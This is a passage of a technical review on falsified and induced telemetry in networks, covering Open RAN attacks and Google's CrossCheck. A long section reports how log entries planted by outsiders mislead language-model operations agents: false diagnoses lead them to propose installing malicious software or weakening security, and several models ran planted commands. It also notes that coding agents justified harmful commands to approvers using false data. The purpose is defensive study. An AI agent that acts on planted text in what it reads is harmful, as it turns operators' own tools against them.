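Taking the median of the changes did not stop the attack, even though only a fifth of the cells were malicious. The server used 10 randomly chosen cells in each round. The median of ten values is normally the average of the middle two, so five false values on the same side are enough to corrupt it. The chance that at least five of the ten cells are malicious is about 2.5 per cent in any one round, but about 92 per cent for at least one round in 100, and one such round can ruin the model. An operator who samples a few collectors at a time therefore needs an honest majority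 in every sample, which is a much stricter condition than an honest majority overall.

Zheng and Li got much better results by rejecting updates of abnormal size and then taking the median of the rest. With this method, the error for internet traffic in Milan was 0.123, even though the malicious cells had reduced their updates to pass the size check.

### A cell that attracts other operators' customers

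Newer experiments use working Open RAN controllers. Aizikovich and colleagues connected an open-source controller to a simulated radio network of six cells and 50 handsets. They assumed that different companies ran the cells and earned money for each handset they served, so a company would profit from making its cell look better than it was.

The malicious cell trained its own copy of the model that forecasts service quality. It then used the copy to find small changes to its reports that would move the forecast into a higher quality category. In response to the altered reports, the controller sent more handsets to the cell, whose average number of handsets rose from 4.27 to 10.61. This is an increase of 148.5 per cent, not 248.5 per cent as the paper's abstract states. One neighbour's average fell from 14.34 to 8.21. When two cells attacked at once, the same neighbour lost about half its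 handsets.

To detect the attack, the researchers trained a neural network for each cell to compress and reconstruct the cell's normal readings. A second network reconstructed the readings from their compressed form and an average of the other cells' compressed readings. If the result differed too much from the cell's report, the system marked the report as untrusted. In the test, the system detected every attack, 95.8 per cent of its alarms were correct, and its overall accuracy was 99.2 per cent.

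Comparing a cell with its neighbours is a sensible use of redundancy, since a cell that gains handsets should usually take them from nearby cells. But how much the comparison helped is unclear, because the figures for the version that looked at each cell alone contradict each other. That version reportedly caught every attack, with 93.2 per cent of its alarms correct and an accuracy of 91.7 per cent, but a detector that misses nothing cannot have an accuracy below its share of correct alarms. The attack was also designed to fool only the forecasting model, so one that targeted the detector too would be a harder test.

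*Rogue Cell* assumes that the attacker knows which steering method the network uses. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) describes attacks that do not require access to the target model. The attacks targeted an xApp that classifies radio interference, on an over-the-air LTE and 5G testbed, and a power-saving rApp on a commercial emulator. They remained effective against models trained on hostile examples, although such training was one of the defences that worked for Apruzzese and colleagues.

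### Detecting falsified indicators

Alimohammadi and colleagues tested a more general detector that checks reports before any xApp uses them. They assumed an attacker who has taken over part of a base station or can alter messages on the E2 interface. They analysed six uses of the controller and rated traffic steering and energy saving as the most dangerous to attack, because false reports could cause mass handovers or switch off cells that people are using.

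They ran a commercial emulator for three hours with three base stations and 50 handsets. The emulator recorded each handset's throughput, resource blocks and packets in both directions every second. To falsify a handset's data, they fitted a multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve for several related quantities) to these six values. They then multiplied the means and covariances by 1.2 to 1.5 and used the result to replace the real readings.

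The detector was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent neural network that processes readings in order and retains information from earlier ones. Its detection rate ranged from 62 to 99 per cent, and was higher for larger falsifications and longer sequences of readings. The check took 40 to 50 milliseconds, which is fast enough for most near-real-time decisions but too slow for the fastest.

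In a follow-up, *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework*, Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2025) got much better results. They ran the detector as an xApp on a working controller and gave it ten readings at a time.

| Means and covariances multiplied by | Falsified readings detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 98.29% | 0.01% |
| 1.3 | 97.99% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 99.40% | 0.02% |
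| 1.5 | 99.00% | 0.01% |

The size of the falsification no longer made much difference. Checking 500 handsets took about 74 milliseconds of each one-second cycle. At a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent, 500 handsets reporting every second would still produce about 180 false alarms an hour, so the operator would need to respond automatically, for example by discarding the reading.

These rates may overstate how well the detector would perform against a careful attacker. If the false values were separate random draws, as the description suggests, they would lack the continuity of real traffic from one second to the next. The detector may have responded to this irregularity rather than to the higher traffic level. The experiments did not test an attacker who multiplied every real reading by 1.2, which would preserve the continuity.

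### Why small and induced changes are hard to detect

Suppose a handset's throughput averages 10 megabits per second with a standard deviation of 4. Inflating the reports by 20 per cent adds 2, or half a standard deviation, so a single reading of 12 is unremarkable. The average of ten independent readings has a standard deviation of about 1.3, so an extra 2 starts to look suspicious. With 64 readings, the standard deviation of the average is 0.5 and the change is obvious. Real readings taken one second apart are not independent, so the detector would need more of them, and the controller may act on the false reports before the detector has enough.

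Alimohammadi and colleagues point out that smaller falsifications will probably do less damage, but this depends on how close the true value is to a threshold at which the network acts. If an energy-saving rule switches off a cell when its load falls below 20 per cent, an attacker could trigger it by reporting a true load of 22 per cent as 19. That change of about 14 per cent is smaller than any in the experiments, but it could disconnect everyone in the cell. An operator could reduce this risk by requiring the load to stay low for several minutes before the cell switches off, which would use a little more energy.

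The attacker can also increase the falsification gradually. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that their detector may miss slow poisoning if its training data does not cover the full range of normal conditions. Retraining it regularly would help it handle new conditions, but would also let the attacker shift what counts as normal, as on the Abilene backbone.

When an attacker induces a real change, such as by using handsets to keep a cell busy, the reports may contain nothing false. Radio interference likewise causes a real drop in signal quality. The follow-up study left radio effects out of its testbed and treated them as a matter of robustness rather than security, because natural and deliberate disturbances both reach the controller as changes in the reported figures. As with link delays, a better detector cannot separate two causes that produce the same readings. The operator can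 only look for other evidence or limit how much the controller may change at once.

### What the standards protect

3GPP and the O-RAN Alliance write most of the relevant standards. 3GPP, which standardises mobile networks, defines the main handset and base station measurements. The O-RAN Alliance defines how base stations report these measurements to the controllers. One of its working groups publishes threat models and security requirements.

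According to Alimohammadi and colleagues, current Open RAN security work mostly concerns earlier stages, such as approving and authorising xApps and authenticating E2 connections with certificates. O-RAN specifications also provide ways to secure the controller's platform. These measures keep out unknown equipment and unauthorised software, but an approved base station with a valid certificate can still send false figures, and a paying customer's handset can still misreport its signal.

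None of the safeguards that Apruzzese and colleagues describe requires the network to check handset reports against its own counters. Their own detector instead looks for unusual patterns in the reports over time. In the channel-quality example, they assume that the base station trusts handset reports, because security checks would add delay and defeat the purpose of predicting channel quality quickly. They also warn that verifying positions would be expensive and that attackers can break some of the verification methods.

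A partial check should still be possible for slower decisions. A base station can estimate a handset's distance from the timing of its transmissions, and Mayhoub and colleagues describe an xApp that already uses this timing to detect floods of connection requests. The operator could compare the estimate with the position the handset claims. This would catch a handset that only falsified its coordinates, but one with modified radio software could also transmit slightly late to appear farther away. Timing measurements from several base stations would be harder to fake together, if the handset is within range of more than one.

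## Planted log entries that mislead language-model operations agents

The attacks described so far falsify numbers or cause real conditions that instruments then measure. Some operators now also use operations agents, which read the text in their records. An operations agent is a large language model connected to tools for investigating a system and, in some designs, repairing it. An outsider who can get a sentence into a log can suggest to the agent both an explanation for a fault and a harmful repair.

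Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) tested this attack and a defence against it in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*. (AIOps is the use of AI in IT operations.) They experimented on web applications rather than routers, but network agents read the same kinds of record. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey covering both network and IT operations, warns that manipulated telemetry can mislead agents in either field.

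### How an operations agent finds and repairs a fault

The agent uses three kinds of records. Logs are text entries about single events, such as a failed login. Metrics are series of numbers, such as memory use each second. Traces record the path of one request through all the services that handle it.

An investigation starts when an alert goes off, when someone files a ticket, or at a scheduled time. The model chooses a tool, such as a log search, and the software runs it and adds the result to the model's input. The model then chooses the next tool. When it has a diagnosis, it sends the cause and a proposed repair to an engineer or to software that carries out the repair.

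In one of Pasquini and colleagues' examples, a website was returning many errors. The agent listed the available metrics and read those for transmission errors, dropped packets and memory. It then read the web server's log, looked at the traces and submitted its diagnosis.

### How outsiders' text gets into the records

When a request fails, a well-designed application logs enough detail for an engineer to work out why. If a visitor requests a page that does not exist, the log may include the requested address and the text the browser sent to identify itself. After a failed login, it may include the username. The visitor chose all of this text, so anyone who can reach the public website can write in its log without breaking in. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists domain-name queries and email headers as other fields that attackers can fill in.

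The log entry accurately records the text the server received, so signing the log would not help. The failed requests also raise the error count, which may set off the alert that starts the agent. That count is an induced measurement, because the errors did happen.

At least one commercial product had this weakness. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes how researchers at the security company put instructions into a request header, which Google's cloud service logged. The assistant Gemini Cloud Assist followed those instructions when a customer asked it to explain the log entry. Google has since fixed the flaw, as SecurityWeek reported.

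### Why a false diagnosis works better than an open instruction

Prompt injection means planting text that a language model treats as an instruction, such as an order to ignore its previous task. Developers train their models to resist such orders, and companies sell filters designed to detect them. Pasquini and colleagues instead planted a false diagnosis that gave a plausible cause for the errors and recommended a repair that would make the system less secure. The agent's task was already to find a cause and a repair, so the planted text contained little that a filter for task-changing instructions could detect.

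To check that the wording mattered, they sent ten standard prompt-injection phrases by the same route, using the combination of agent, model and application that had been easiest to attack. None of the phrases worked, whereas false diagnoses had worked in all 15 attempts. In 53.6 per cent of the runs with standard phrases, the agent recognised the text as malicious, and in 42.9 per cent it ignored it. (These percentages fit 28 runs, although ten phrases tried three times each should give 30.)

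Other experiments had similar results. Pandey and Bhujang asked the small model GPT-4o mini to classify security logs. Direct orders never made it label an attack as harmless, but false claims to come from a security administrator succeeded 68 per cent of the time without a defence. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested general-purpose agents running on GPT-5.2. Against existing defences, open instructions succeeded at most 0.7 per cent of the time, while false data disguised as trusted data succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time.

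### How often the attack succeeded

Pasquini and colleagues automated the attack in a tool called AIOpsDoom, which needs no inside knowledge of the target. They tried it on three test applications from AIOpsLab, a benchmark for operations agents: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site. They used two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-4.1 (2025). Flash also supervises the agent's workflow and lets it learn from past failures.

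In each attack, the attacker tried to make the agent install software from a malicious source, go back to a version with known flaws, or weaken a security setting. Five runs of each combination made 180 attacks in all, and each part of the table breaks down the same 180.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Social network | 97% |
| Online shop | 92% |
| Hotel booking | 82% |
| ReAct | 91% |
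| Flash | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% |

The 2025 and 2026 versions of *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* report different average attack success rates. The 2025 version covered only the social network and the hotel site. Its detailed results add up to 107 successes in 120 attacks, which matches the published average of 89.2 per cent. The 2026 version added the shop and gives an average of 90 per cent, or 162 of 180. For Flash with GPT-4.1, the combination that best resisted the attack, the rate was 76.7 per cent (23 of 30) in the first version and 82.2 per cent (37 of 45) in the second. One chart in the 2026 version shows 20 failed attacks, although an average of 90 per cent implies 18.

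The hotel site was harder to attack because outsiders could write only to its traces, which stored only the addresses of requests. Encoding the planted text as a web address distorted it, and the agent often ignored it. In the shop, most failed attacks failed because the planted text was lost among the other records and never reached the agent. The agent recognised the attack in only a few of the failed runs.

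These rates measure how often the agent proposed a repair that matched the attacker's aim, not how often a break-in was completed. Another language model made that comparison, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked 20 of its decisions by hand. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be above 10 per cent.

The applications also had no real fault. The attacker's own requests caused the errors, so the agent had no evidence of a real breakdown to weigh against the false diagnosis. The attack might succeed less often during a real outage, when the records contain signs of the true cause. However, an attacker can usually try again after a failure. The attack also worked in 11 of 15 runs when the agent started on a schedule rather than in response to an alert.

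### Results with newer models

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026, including several newer than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The test planted harmful commands in 32 cloud logs and error reports, often disguised as official repair steps, and presented each record to each model five times. Software intercepted the commands before they could do damage.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran it when told only to investigate | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command with harmless logs |
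|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 ran the planted command in 8.8 per cent of the attacks and some other dangerous command in about 7 per cent. Those other commands may have nothing to do with the attack, because the model also ran dangerous commands in 18 per cent of the trials with harmless logs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it ran other dangerous commands in 19.4 per cent of the attacks and none in the trials with harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it. These figures are rough because dangerous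 commands were identified by matching simple text patterns.

Newer models seem to resist better, but a low attack success rate is not necessarily safe. If every attempt had an independent 8.8 per cent chance of success, an attacker making 20 attempts would have an 84 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. *LogJack* planted commands, while AIOpsDoom planted false diagnoses without commands, so their rates are not directly comparable. Neither test includes a GPT-6 or Claude 5 model, so it is unclear how well the current generation would resist.

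### Filters for prompt injection

Pasquini and colleagues ran three filters on every line the agent received. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 caught none of the planted diagnoses. DataSentinel, a research system, caught 15 per cent. None of the filters flagged a harmless line, but this means little for PromptShields and Prompt-Guard 2 because they flagged no lines at all.

Shah's results were similar. Microsoft's filter caught 1 of the 32 planted records, Google's caught none, and an open-source filter caught 1 but also flagged a harmless record. Amazon's did not inspect the results of tool calls. The other filters caught the same planted text when Shah removed the log formatting around it. Presumably they had been trained on ordinary prose, and the timestamps and service names made the text look routine.

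Pandey and Bhujang tried simpler measures. They labelled each field as untrusted data, replaced suspicious phrases, or restricted the model to a few fixed answers. The attacks' average success rate fell from 26.6 per cent with no defence to 11.8 per cent with fixed answers. Those averages include two kinds of attack that hardly ever worked. For the other two, false authority and imitation of the log's structure, the average fell from about 50 to about 24 per cent. Fixed answers cannot undo the effect of false evidence, because the model still uses that evidence to choose among them.

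### How AIOpsShield removes outsiders' text

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, finds the fields that outsiders can write to and hides their contents from the agent, without checking whether the text is malicious.

Most of the work takes place before the operator starts using the agent. A program explores the application and lists where the application accepts input, and the operator can add any places the program missed. The program then sends requests with a harmless marker, a unique string of characters, in every field it can change. AIOpsShield searches all the logs, metrics and traces for the marker. Outsiders can write to any telemetry field that contains it.

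AIOpsShield then builds templates to find those fields in future records. It works out the structure of strictly formatted records automatically. For looser log entries, a language model writes a search pattern that picks out each part of the entry. The software tests the pattern on several versions of the entry with random text in place of the marker, and prompts the model to try again if the pattern fails. Pasquini and colleagues recommend that a person check the patterns too. The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates.

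Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield intercepts each record before it reaches the agent and replaces the untrusted parts with placeholders. For example, in an entry about an unregistered user, it replaces a long, strange username with "User#12". The same text always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still tell whether a hundred failed logins involved one username or a hundred. Engineers can still read the original records.

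This approach suits operations agents because they seldom need to know exactly what a visitor typed, whereas an email assistant has to read the email. When Choi and colleagues protected GPT-5.2 by stripping punctuation that could imitate the structure of a data file, its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 84.8 to 67.9 per cent.

### What AIOpsShield achieved

None of the repeated attacks succeeded with AIOpsShield in place. However, the defence used the same exploring and testing software as the attack to find the writable fields, so an attacker with a different tool might find a field that it missed. Pasquini and colleagues reply that the defender has the advantage of being able to read the application's source code, which an outsider usually cannot do.

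To test whether hiding the text made the agent worse at its job, the researchers gave Flash with GPT-4.1 twelve ordinary tasks, three times each. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. They conclude that the effect on normal work is negligible.

The test was too small to establish that. The agent failed five of the twelve tasks every time in both conditions, so those tasks could not have revealed any loss. With so few runs, a drop of ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. The tasks also involved only two kinds of fault, a wrongly configured port and a missing database user, and neither depends on what a visitor typed. If a malformed address crashed a service, the placeholder would hide the most useful clue, and the agent would need an engineer to look at the original record.

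### Attacks that AIOpsShield does not cover

AIOpsShield cannot protect the agent from text that arrives by another route, such as a support ticket, a repair manual or a malicious tool. It may also miss entries with no regular structure.

Replacing text does not stop attackers from manipulating metrics. An attacker can still send thousands of bad requests, and the agent will correctly read that errors have risen. An intruder who controls a collector can invent metrics or write false text in a field that AIOpsShield treats as trustworthy because no outsider could write there during setup.

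*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of an attack that contains no suspicious text. A coding agent recommends software libraries according to how often they have worked. An attacker falsely reports that the secure libraries fail and that a malicious one works, so the agent starts recommending the malicious one. The paper suggests comparing the events that clients sent with the events that arrived, and looking for a single customer who accounts for most of the bad results. The first check would expose a collector that adds or drops reports. A client that sends false reports would pass that check, but the second might catch it.

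A more ambitious option is to change the format of the records. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) proposes signed records whose main part contains only fields of fixed types, with free text stored separately. The agent can still fetch the text, but it is labelled as untrusted. The signatures reveal whether someone has altered, removed or reordered records in transit. Like the integrity checks for packet telemetry, they do not help if an attacker controls the machine that produces the records.

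### Whether a second source would help

An operator can check many planted diagnoses against records that an outsider cannot write. Suppose an attacker plants a log entry to blame a sudden rise in errors on an outdated web server. The package records show which version is installed, and the change history shows when it last changed. If the same version has run for months without trouble, it is a poor explanation for errors that began ten minutes ago. The operator can also request a page known to exist. If it loads normally, the requests, not the server, are probably causing the errors.

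Metrics are a weaker check than they appear. The attacker causes real errors, so the error count matches the symptom described in the planted diagnosis. Only a record with information about the supposed cause can show that the diagnosis is wrong.

This is an inference from how the attack works. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how many planted diagnoses such checks would stop. The survey of network and IT agents recommends comparing telemetry from different sources and forbids untrusted text from causing a change without an independent check, but nobody has tested its procedure.

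Giving the agent access to other sources is not enough. In the website example, the agent read three metrics before it reached the planted log entry, and it read the traces afterwards. It also looked up the exact version of the web server, which the attacker had not supplied, and added it to the false diagnosis without testing whether the planted explanation was true. An engineer reviewing the proposal might trust it more because it included this accurate detail.

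Agents often use evidence poorly even when nobody is attacking them. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that one diagnosis agent often failed to examine all the available files and tended to settle on the first anomaly it found. In *APTInvestBench* (2026), which tests how well agents investigate intrusions, the agents gathered enough evidence for an average of 44.3 per cent of the attacker's actions that the records could have supported, but their reports cited enough for only 25.0 per cent. Having separate, fixed software run the checks before any repair would therefore be safer than relying on the agent to think of them.

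A second agent that reads the same log adds no independent evidence, because it receives the same planted text. Across the 180 attacks, GPT-4o accepted the false repair 96 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 84 per cent. Models tend to make the same mistakes, but even if these two made theirs independently, both would accept the false repair about 81 per cent of the time.

A second agent would be more useful if it could read only records that outsiders cannot write. If it found no support for the first agent's diagnosis, the software could hold the repair and call an engineer. This too is untested, and it could produce many unnecessary calls, since an agent that solves only half of its ordinary tasks will often disagree with another even when there is no attack. The operator could require the check only for risky repairs, such as adding a new source of software, and skip it for simpler ones,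 such as restarting a service.

Having an engineer approve an agent's actions helps only if the engineer looks at the evidence. Choi and colleagues found that coding agents asked for permission before running a harmful command, but justified the command with an explanation based on the false data. An approval screen for an operations agent should therefore show the original log entries behind the diagnosis and mark the parts that came from outside.

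## CrossCheck: comparing a controller's inputs with router counters

*CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google has tried on the live network between its data centres. The system compares the inputs of the controller that routes traffic with independent readings from the routers, and alerts an operator if they disagree. The researchers built it to catch software bugs. An attacker who falsified the same inputs would often cause similar contradictions, though a careful one could avoid many of them.

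### What the controller works from

A wide-area network (WAN) connects an operator's distant sites. Every few minutes, its controller uses two inputs, demand and topology, to decide how to divide traffic among the available paths. Demand is a table of how much traffic enters the network at each router bound for each other router. With 100 routers where traffic can enter and leave, the table has about 10,000 entries. Topology is a map of the working links and their capacities. The map includes capacities because a link is often a bundle of cables, and cutting some of them reduces the link's capacity without disconnecting it.

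Usually the servers that send the traffic measure the demand, and the routers report which links are up. Other programs combine these reports in stages before they reach the controller. This takes dozens of services and millions of lines of code, and a bug in any of them can turn correct readings into a wrong input.

Krentsel and colleagues studied the internal reports on all major outages in one large cloud operator's WAN from 2019 to 2024. The most common root cause was wrong inputs to the controller, which caused more than a third of the outages. In one outage, new software on the servers added up the demand incorrectly, so the controller planned for only part of the traffic. In another, the servers measured demand correctly but then throttled the traffic by mistake, so less of it reached the network than the controller had planned for. The researchers also found a router bug that sent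 some telemetry messages twice, with one copy reporting that no packets had arrived. The control software therefore treated working interfaces as faulty and removed them from the map.

The study gives no total number of outages and covers a single operator, which Krentsel and colleagues identify as Google in their conference slides. Engineers at other cloud companies told them informally that wrong inputs were a common cause of outages at those companies too. An older study of more than 100 Google outages did not find wrong inputs to be the leading cause, possibly because operators had not yet fixed many of the other problems.

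### A map with a third of the capacity missing

One of these outages, which Google Cloud reported in February 2023, began with an update to the programs that build a map of each region. The update introduced a timing bug that sometimes made the programs finish before every router had reported its links, so some regional maps lacked many working links. Another program joined the regional maps into a global one, which was missing about a third of the network's real capacity.

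The controller then calculated the best paths for this smaller network. Suppose the real network could carry 1,200 units of traffic and the demand was 900. If the controller's map showed only 800 units of capacity, at least 100 units of traffic would have no path, although the real network had 300 units to spare. In the actual outage, this caused throttling and congestion.

The controller had fixed sanity checks that rejected an empty map or a map with an empty region, but this map had some capacity in every region. In another outage, a similar check looked for metropolitan areas that had lost all their routers. It missed a bug that had removed many routers from many areas, but not all the routers from any one area.

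A stricter rule that rejected any map showing a sudden loss of a fifth of the network's capacity would also reject a correct map after an earthquake, when the controller most needs an up-to-date one. The faulty map showed a network that could have existed, so the only way to recognise the error was to compare the map with the network's actual state.

### Relations that correct readings should satisfy

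CrossCheck collects link status, byte counters and forwarding tables from the routers. For link status, each end of a link reports whether it detects a physical signal and whether it receives regular "heartbeat" messages from the other end. CrossCheck samples the byte counters every 10 seconds. The forwarding tables show where each router sends its traffic, and CrossCheck follows each demand entry through them to add up the load each link should carry.

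An invariant is a relation that true measurements must satisfy. CrossCheck uses four invariants for a link from router X to router Y. Krentsel and colleagues measured how well each one held in Google's network over two weeks.

| Invariant | What should be equal | How closely it held |
|---|---|---|
| Status | The link's status as reported by X and by Y | 99.98% of reports agreed |
| Link | Bytes X sent and bytes Y received | Within 4% on 95% of links |
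| Router | All traffic into a router and all traffic out of it | Within 0.21% at 95% of routers |
| Path | Load calculated from demand and load shown by the counters | Within 5.6% on 75% of links and 15.3% on 95% |

The link and router invariants express conservation of flow, so apart from lost packets, all traffic that enters a link or router must leave it. They never hold exactly, because the routers' clocks differ slightly and some packets are still in transit when CrossCheck reads the counters. The path invariant is the loosest because routes may change while CrossCheck collects the forwarding tables.

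CrossCheck treats two estimates of a link's load as equal if they are within 5 per cent of each other. In Google's network, this tolerance covers 96.5 per cent of link comparisons and all router comparisons, but only 71.7 per cent of path comparisons.

### Five votes on the load of each link

If the counters and the demand disagree, either could be wrong, so CrossCheck first repairs the counters by taking a vote among five estimates of each link's load. For a link between routers X and Y, three of the estimates are the counter at X, the counter at Y, and the load calculated from demand. The other two come from applying conservation of flow at X and at Y.

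In an example from Krentsel and colleagues, the counter reading for the link from X to Y is faulty. Router X receives 100, 40 and 60 units on three other links and sends 50 and 70 on two more. The link to Y must carry the rest:

(100 + 40 + 60) − (50 + 70) = 80.

The same calculation at Y gives another estimate. Suppose the counters at both ends of the link wrongly read zero and everything else is correct. The votes are then as follows.

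| Source of the estimate | Load | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Counter at X | 0 | 1 |
| Counter at Y | 0 | 1 |
| Demand and forwarding tables | 80 | 1 |
| Conservation of flow at X | 80 | Up to 1 |
| Conservation of flow at Y | 80 | Up to 1 |

The correct value wins by up to three votes to two. With only the three direct estimates, the two faulty counters would have won.

The flow calculation depends on the loads of the neighbouring links, each of which has three direct estimates too. The five other links at X therefore have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations of estimates. CrossCheck runs 20 rounds instead of trying them all, and in each round it picks one of the three estimates at random for each link. It groups results that are within 5 per cent of each other and takes the largest group as X's estimate. The weight of this vote is the fraction of rounds in that group, so if 18 of the 20 rounds give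 about 80, the weight is 0.9.

Voting on every link at once would still fail if several neighbouring routers had the same bug, because their false readings would support each other. CrossCheck therefore settles the value of one link at a time, starting with the link whose winning estimate has the most support, and repeats the voting with that value fixed. Reliable values from healthy parts of the network gradually spread into the doubtful parts. A network with 1,000 links needs 1,000 repetitions, so repair takes about 9.1 seconds of a total running time of under 10 seconds.

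### Two thresholds for judging demand

After the repair, CrossCheck compares each link's repaired load with the load calculated from demand. A single mismatch is weak evidence of wrong demand data, since a bad counter that the repair missed could also cause it. But a bad counter affects only the links near one router, while a wrong demand entry affects every link on the way from one site to the other, so CrossCheck counts how many links match across the whole network.

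CrossCheck sets two thresholds using data from a period when the operator believes the inputs were correct. The first is the largest mismatch it tolerates on one link. CrossCheck sets this at the 75th percentile of the mismatches in that period, which was 5.588 per cent in Google's network after two weeks of calibration. The second is the share of links that must match. CrossCheck sets this just below the lowest share in the same period, which gave a cutoff of 71.4 per cent. If the share of matching links is at or below this cutoff, CrossCheck reports the demand as wrong.

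This method can detect a 5 per cent error even though it tolerates 5.588 per cent on each link, because ordinary noise has already brought many links close to the limit. Suppose a counter normally shows 3 per cent more traffic than the demand implies. If a bug removes 5 per cent of all demand, the gap on that link grows to about 8 per cent and the link no longer matches. When this happens on enough links, the total that still match falls below the cutoff.

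### Five signals for topology

For topology, CrossCheck decides whether a link is up by a simple majority of five signals. Four are the physical status and heartbeat status from each of the link's two ends, and the fifth is whether the repaired load is greater than zero.

The signals come from different parts of the router, so one bug is unlikely to corrupt them all. In the five years of major outages, Krentsel and colleagues never found simultaneous bugs in two of the three kinds of reading. The vote gave the right answer for every topology error in their outage records, including the missing third of capacity. However, the five signals only show whether a link is up, so they would not reveal that a link had lost half its cables if the map still listed the link at full capacity.

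### Four weeks on a live network

Google's WAN is too important for an experimental program to control, so Krentsel and colleagues ran CrossCheck without letting its verdicts affect the network. For four weeks, it checked live data from a copy of the controller's database.

The comparison needed two corrections first. The calculated loads were consistently about 2 per cent too low, because some routers count packet headers and the demand figures leave them out. The counters also included traffic that left a data centre and turned back at the first router, but the demand table did not.

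CrossCheck raised no false alarms in the four weeks and caught the one wrong input known to have occurred. A new software release had counted all demand twice in the copied database. The share of matching links fell sharply at once, while engineers took most of three days to find the problem on their own. The error did not reach the production controller, but it affected some less important capacity-planning programs.

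The lack of false alarms is more informative than the one detection. A controller that checks its inputs every five minutes does so 288 times a day, so a false positive rate of 1 per cent would produce about three false alarms daily. The detected error, a doubling of all demand, was so large that comparing total demand with total traffic would have revealed it. In a separate test on past data, CrossCheck detected a wrong topology input that had taken all of one router's healthy links out of use and caused an outage.

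### Simulated errors in demand and telemetry

Krentsel and colleagues simulated errors that did not occur in the trial. They took 2,000 snapshots of Google's network, which has on the order of 100 routers and 1,000 links, and 4,000 each of Abilene and the European research network GÉANT. They calculated what the counters should read and added noise to match the production measurements. Then they changed between 5 and 45 per cent of the demand entries by random amounts.

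When the error only removed demand, CrossCheck detected 74 per cent of cases in which the total change was 2 to 3 per cent, and every case of 5 per cent or more. Detection was slightly worse when some entries rose and others fell, as would happen with outdated figures. It fell most on Abilene because that network has few alternative paths, so increases and decreases often cancelled out on the same link.

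The CrossCheck paper tests the repair by setting a growing share of the counters to zero while leaving the demand correct. This caused no false alarms with up to 30 per cent of the counters zeroed. In a comparison of four types of telemetry error, including errors that affected whole routers, false alarms began above about 25 per cent corruption. Missing forwarding tables were much more harmful, causing false alarms once more than 4 per cent of the routers failed to report them.

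The repair depends heavily on the demand estimate's vote. When 30 per cent of GÉANT's counters were faulty, CrossCheck raised false alarms more than 90 per cent of the time without any repair. One round of voting without the demand estimate hardly helped. Adding the estimate helped more than any other step, and the full method brought the rate below 2 per cent.

Topology repair was less complete. In the worst case for GÉANT, faulty routers reported all their links as down and all their counters as zero. With more than a quarter of the routers faulty, the vote corrected about two thirds of the wrong link states.

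### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem states that CrossCheck detects and repairs any corrupted counters on a single link. It assumes that the demand, the forwarding paths and the counters on all other links are correct apart from normal noise, and that the tolerance for treating two estimates as equal covers this noise. The proof uses the vote in the table above, where the other three estimates agree even if both counters on the link are wrong. A link to the outside world has only one counter that belongs to the network, and the other two available estimates outvote it.

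The assumption about noise is strict, because the 5 per cent tolerance covers only 71.7 per cent of the path comparisons in Google's network. If the demand estimate for the link with two faulty counters were 10 per cent too high, it would not count as agreeing with 80, and the two flow estimates could at best tie with the two faulty counters.

The second theorem is about the size of the network. Let *p* be the probability that a link matches when the demand is correct, *p*′ the probability when it is wrong, and Γ a cutoff between them. If the mismatches on all *n* links are independent and follow the same distribution, then

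false positive rate ≤ e^(−*n*·*D*(Γ‖*p*)) and missed errors ≤ e^(−*n*·*D*(Γ‖*p*′)),

where *D*(*x*‖*y*) = *x* ln(*x*/*y*) + (1 − *x*) ln((1 − *x*)/(1 − *y*)). Both kinds of mistake therefore become exponentially rarer as the network grows, just as the share of heads in many coin tosses settles near its expected value.

For example, with *p* = 0.75 and Γ = 0.6, the limit on the false positive rate is 5.4 per cent for Abilene's 54 links, 0.2 per cent for GÉANT's 116 and almost zero for 1,000. But with the trial's cutoff of 0.714, the limit for 1,000 links is 3.5 per cent, which would allow ten false alarms a day, so the theorem does not explain the month without false alarms. A more likely reason is that the calibration placed the cutoff below every score from two normal weeks.

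A route change or a wrong demand entry affects many real links at once, so they are not independent. The simulations still support the general trend, since CrossCheck worked better on the larger networks.

### An attacker who falsifies only the demand

Krentsel and colleagues did not test CrossCheck against an attacker, so its resistance to one can only be inferred from its design. Their simulated errors were random and affected at least 5 per cent of the demand entries, whereas an attacker could choose to alter a single entry.

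Suppose 750 of 1,000 links match in a normal interval. With a cutoff of 71.4 per cent, the demand passes as long as 715 match, so an attacker can make 35 more links mismatch without being detected. In an example from Krentsel and colleagues, each demand entry uses four separate paths with five routers on each, or about 16 links between routers. An attacker could therefore falsify the whole entry for one pair of sites, and the demand would probably still pass. The controller could then reserve far too little capacity between those sites.

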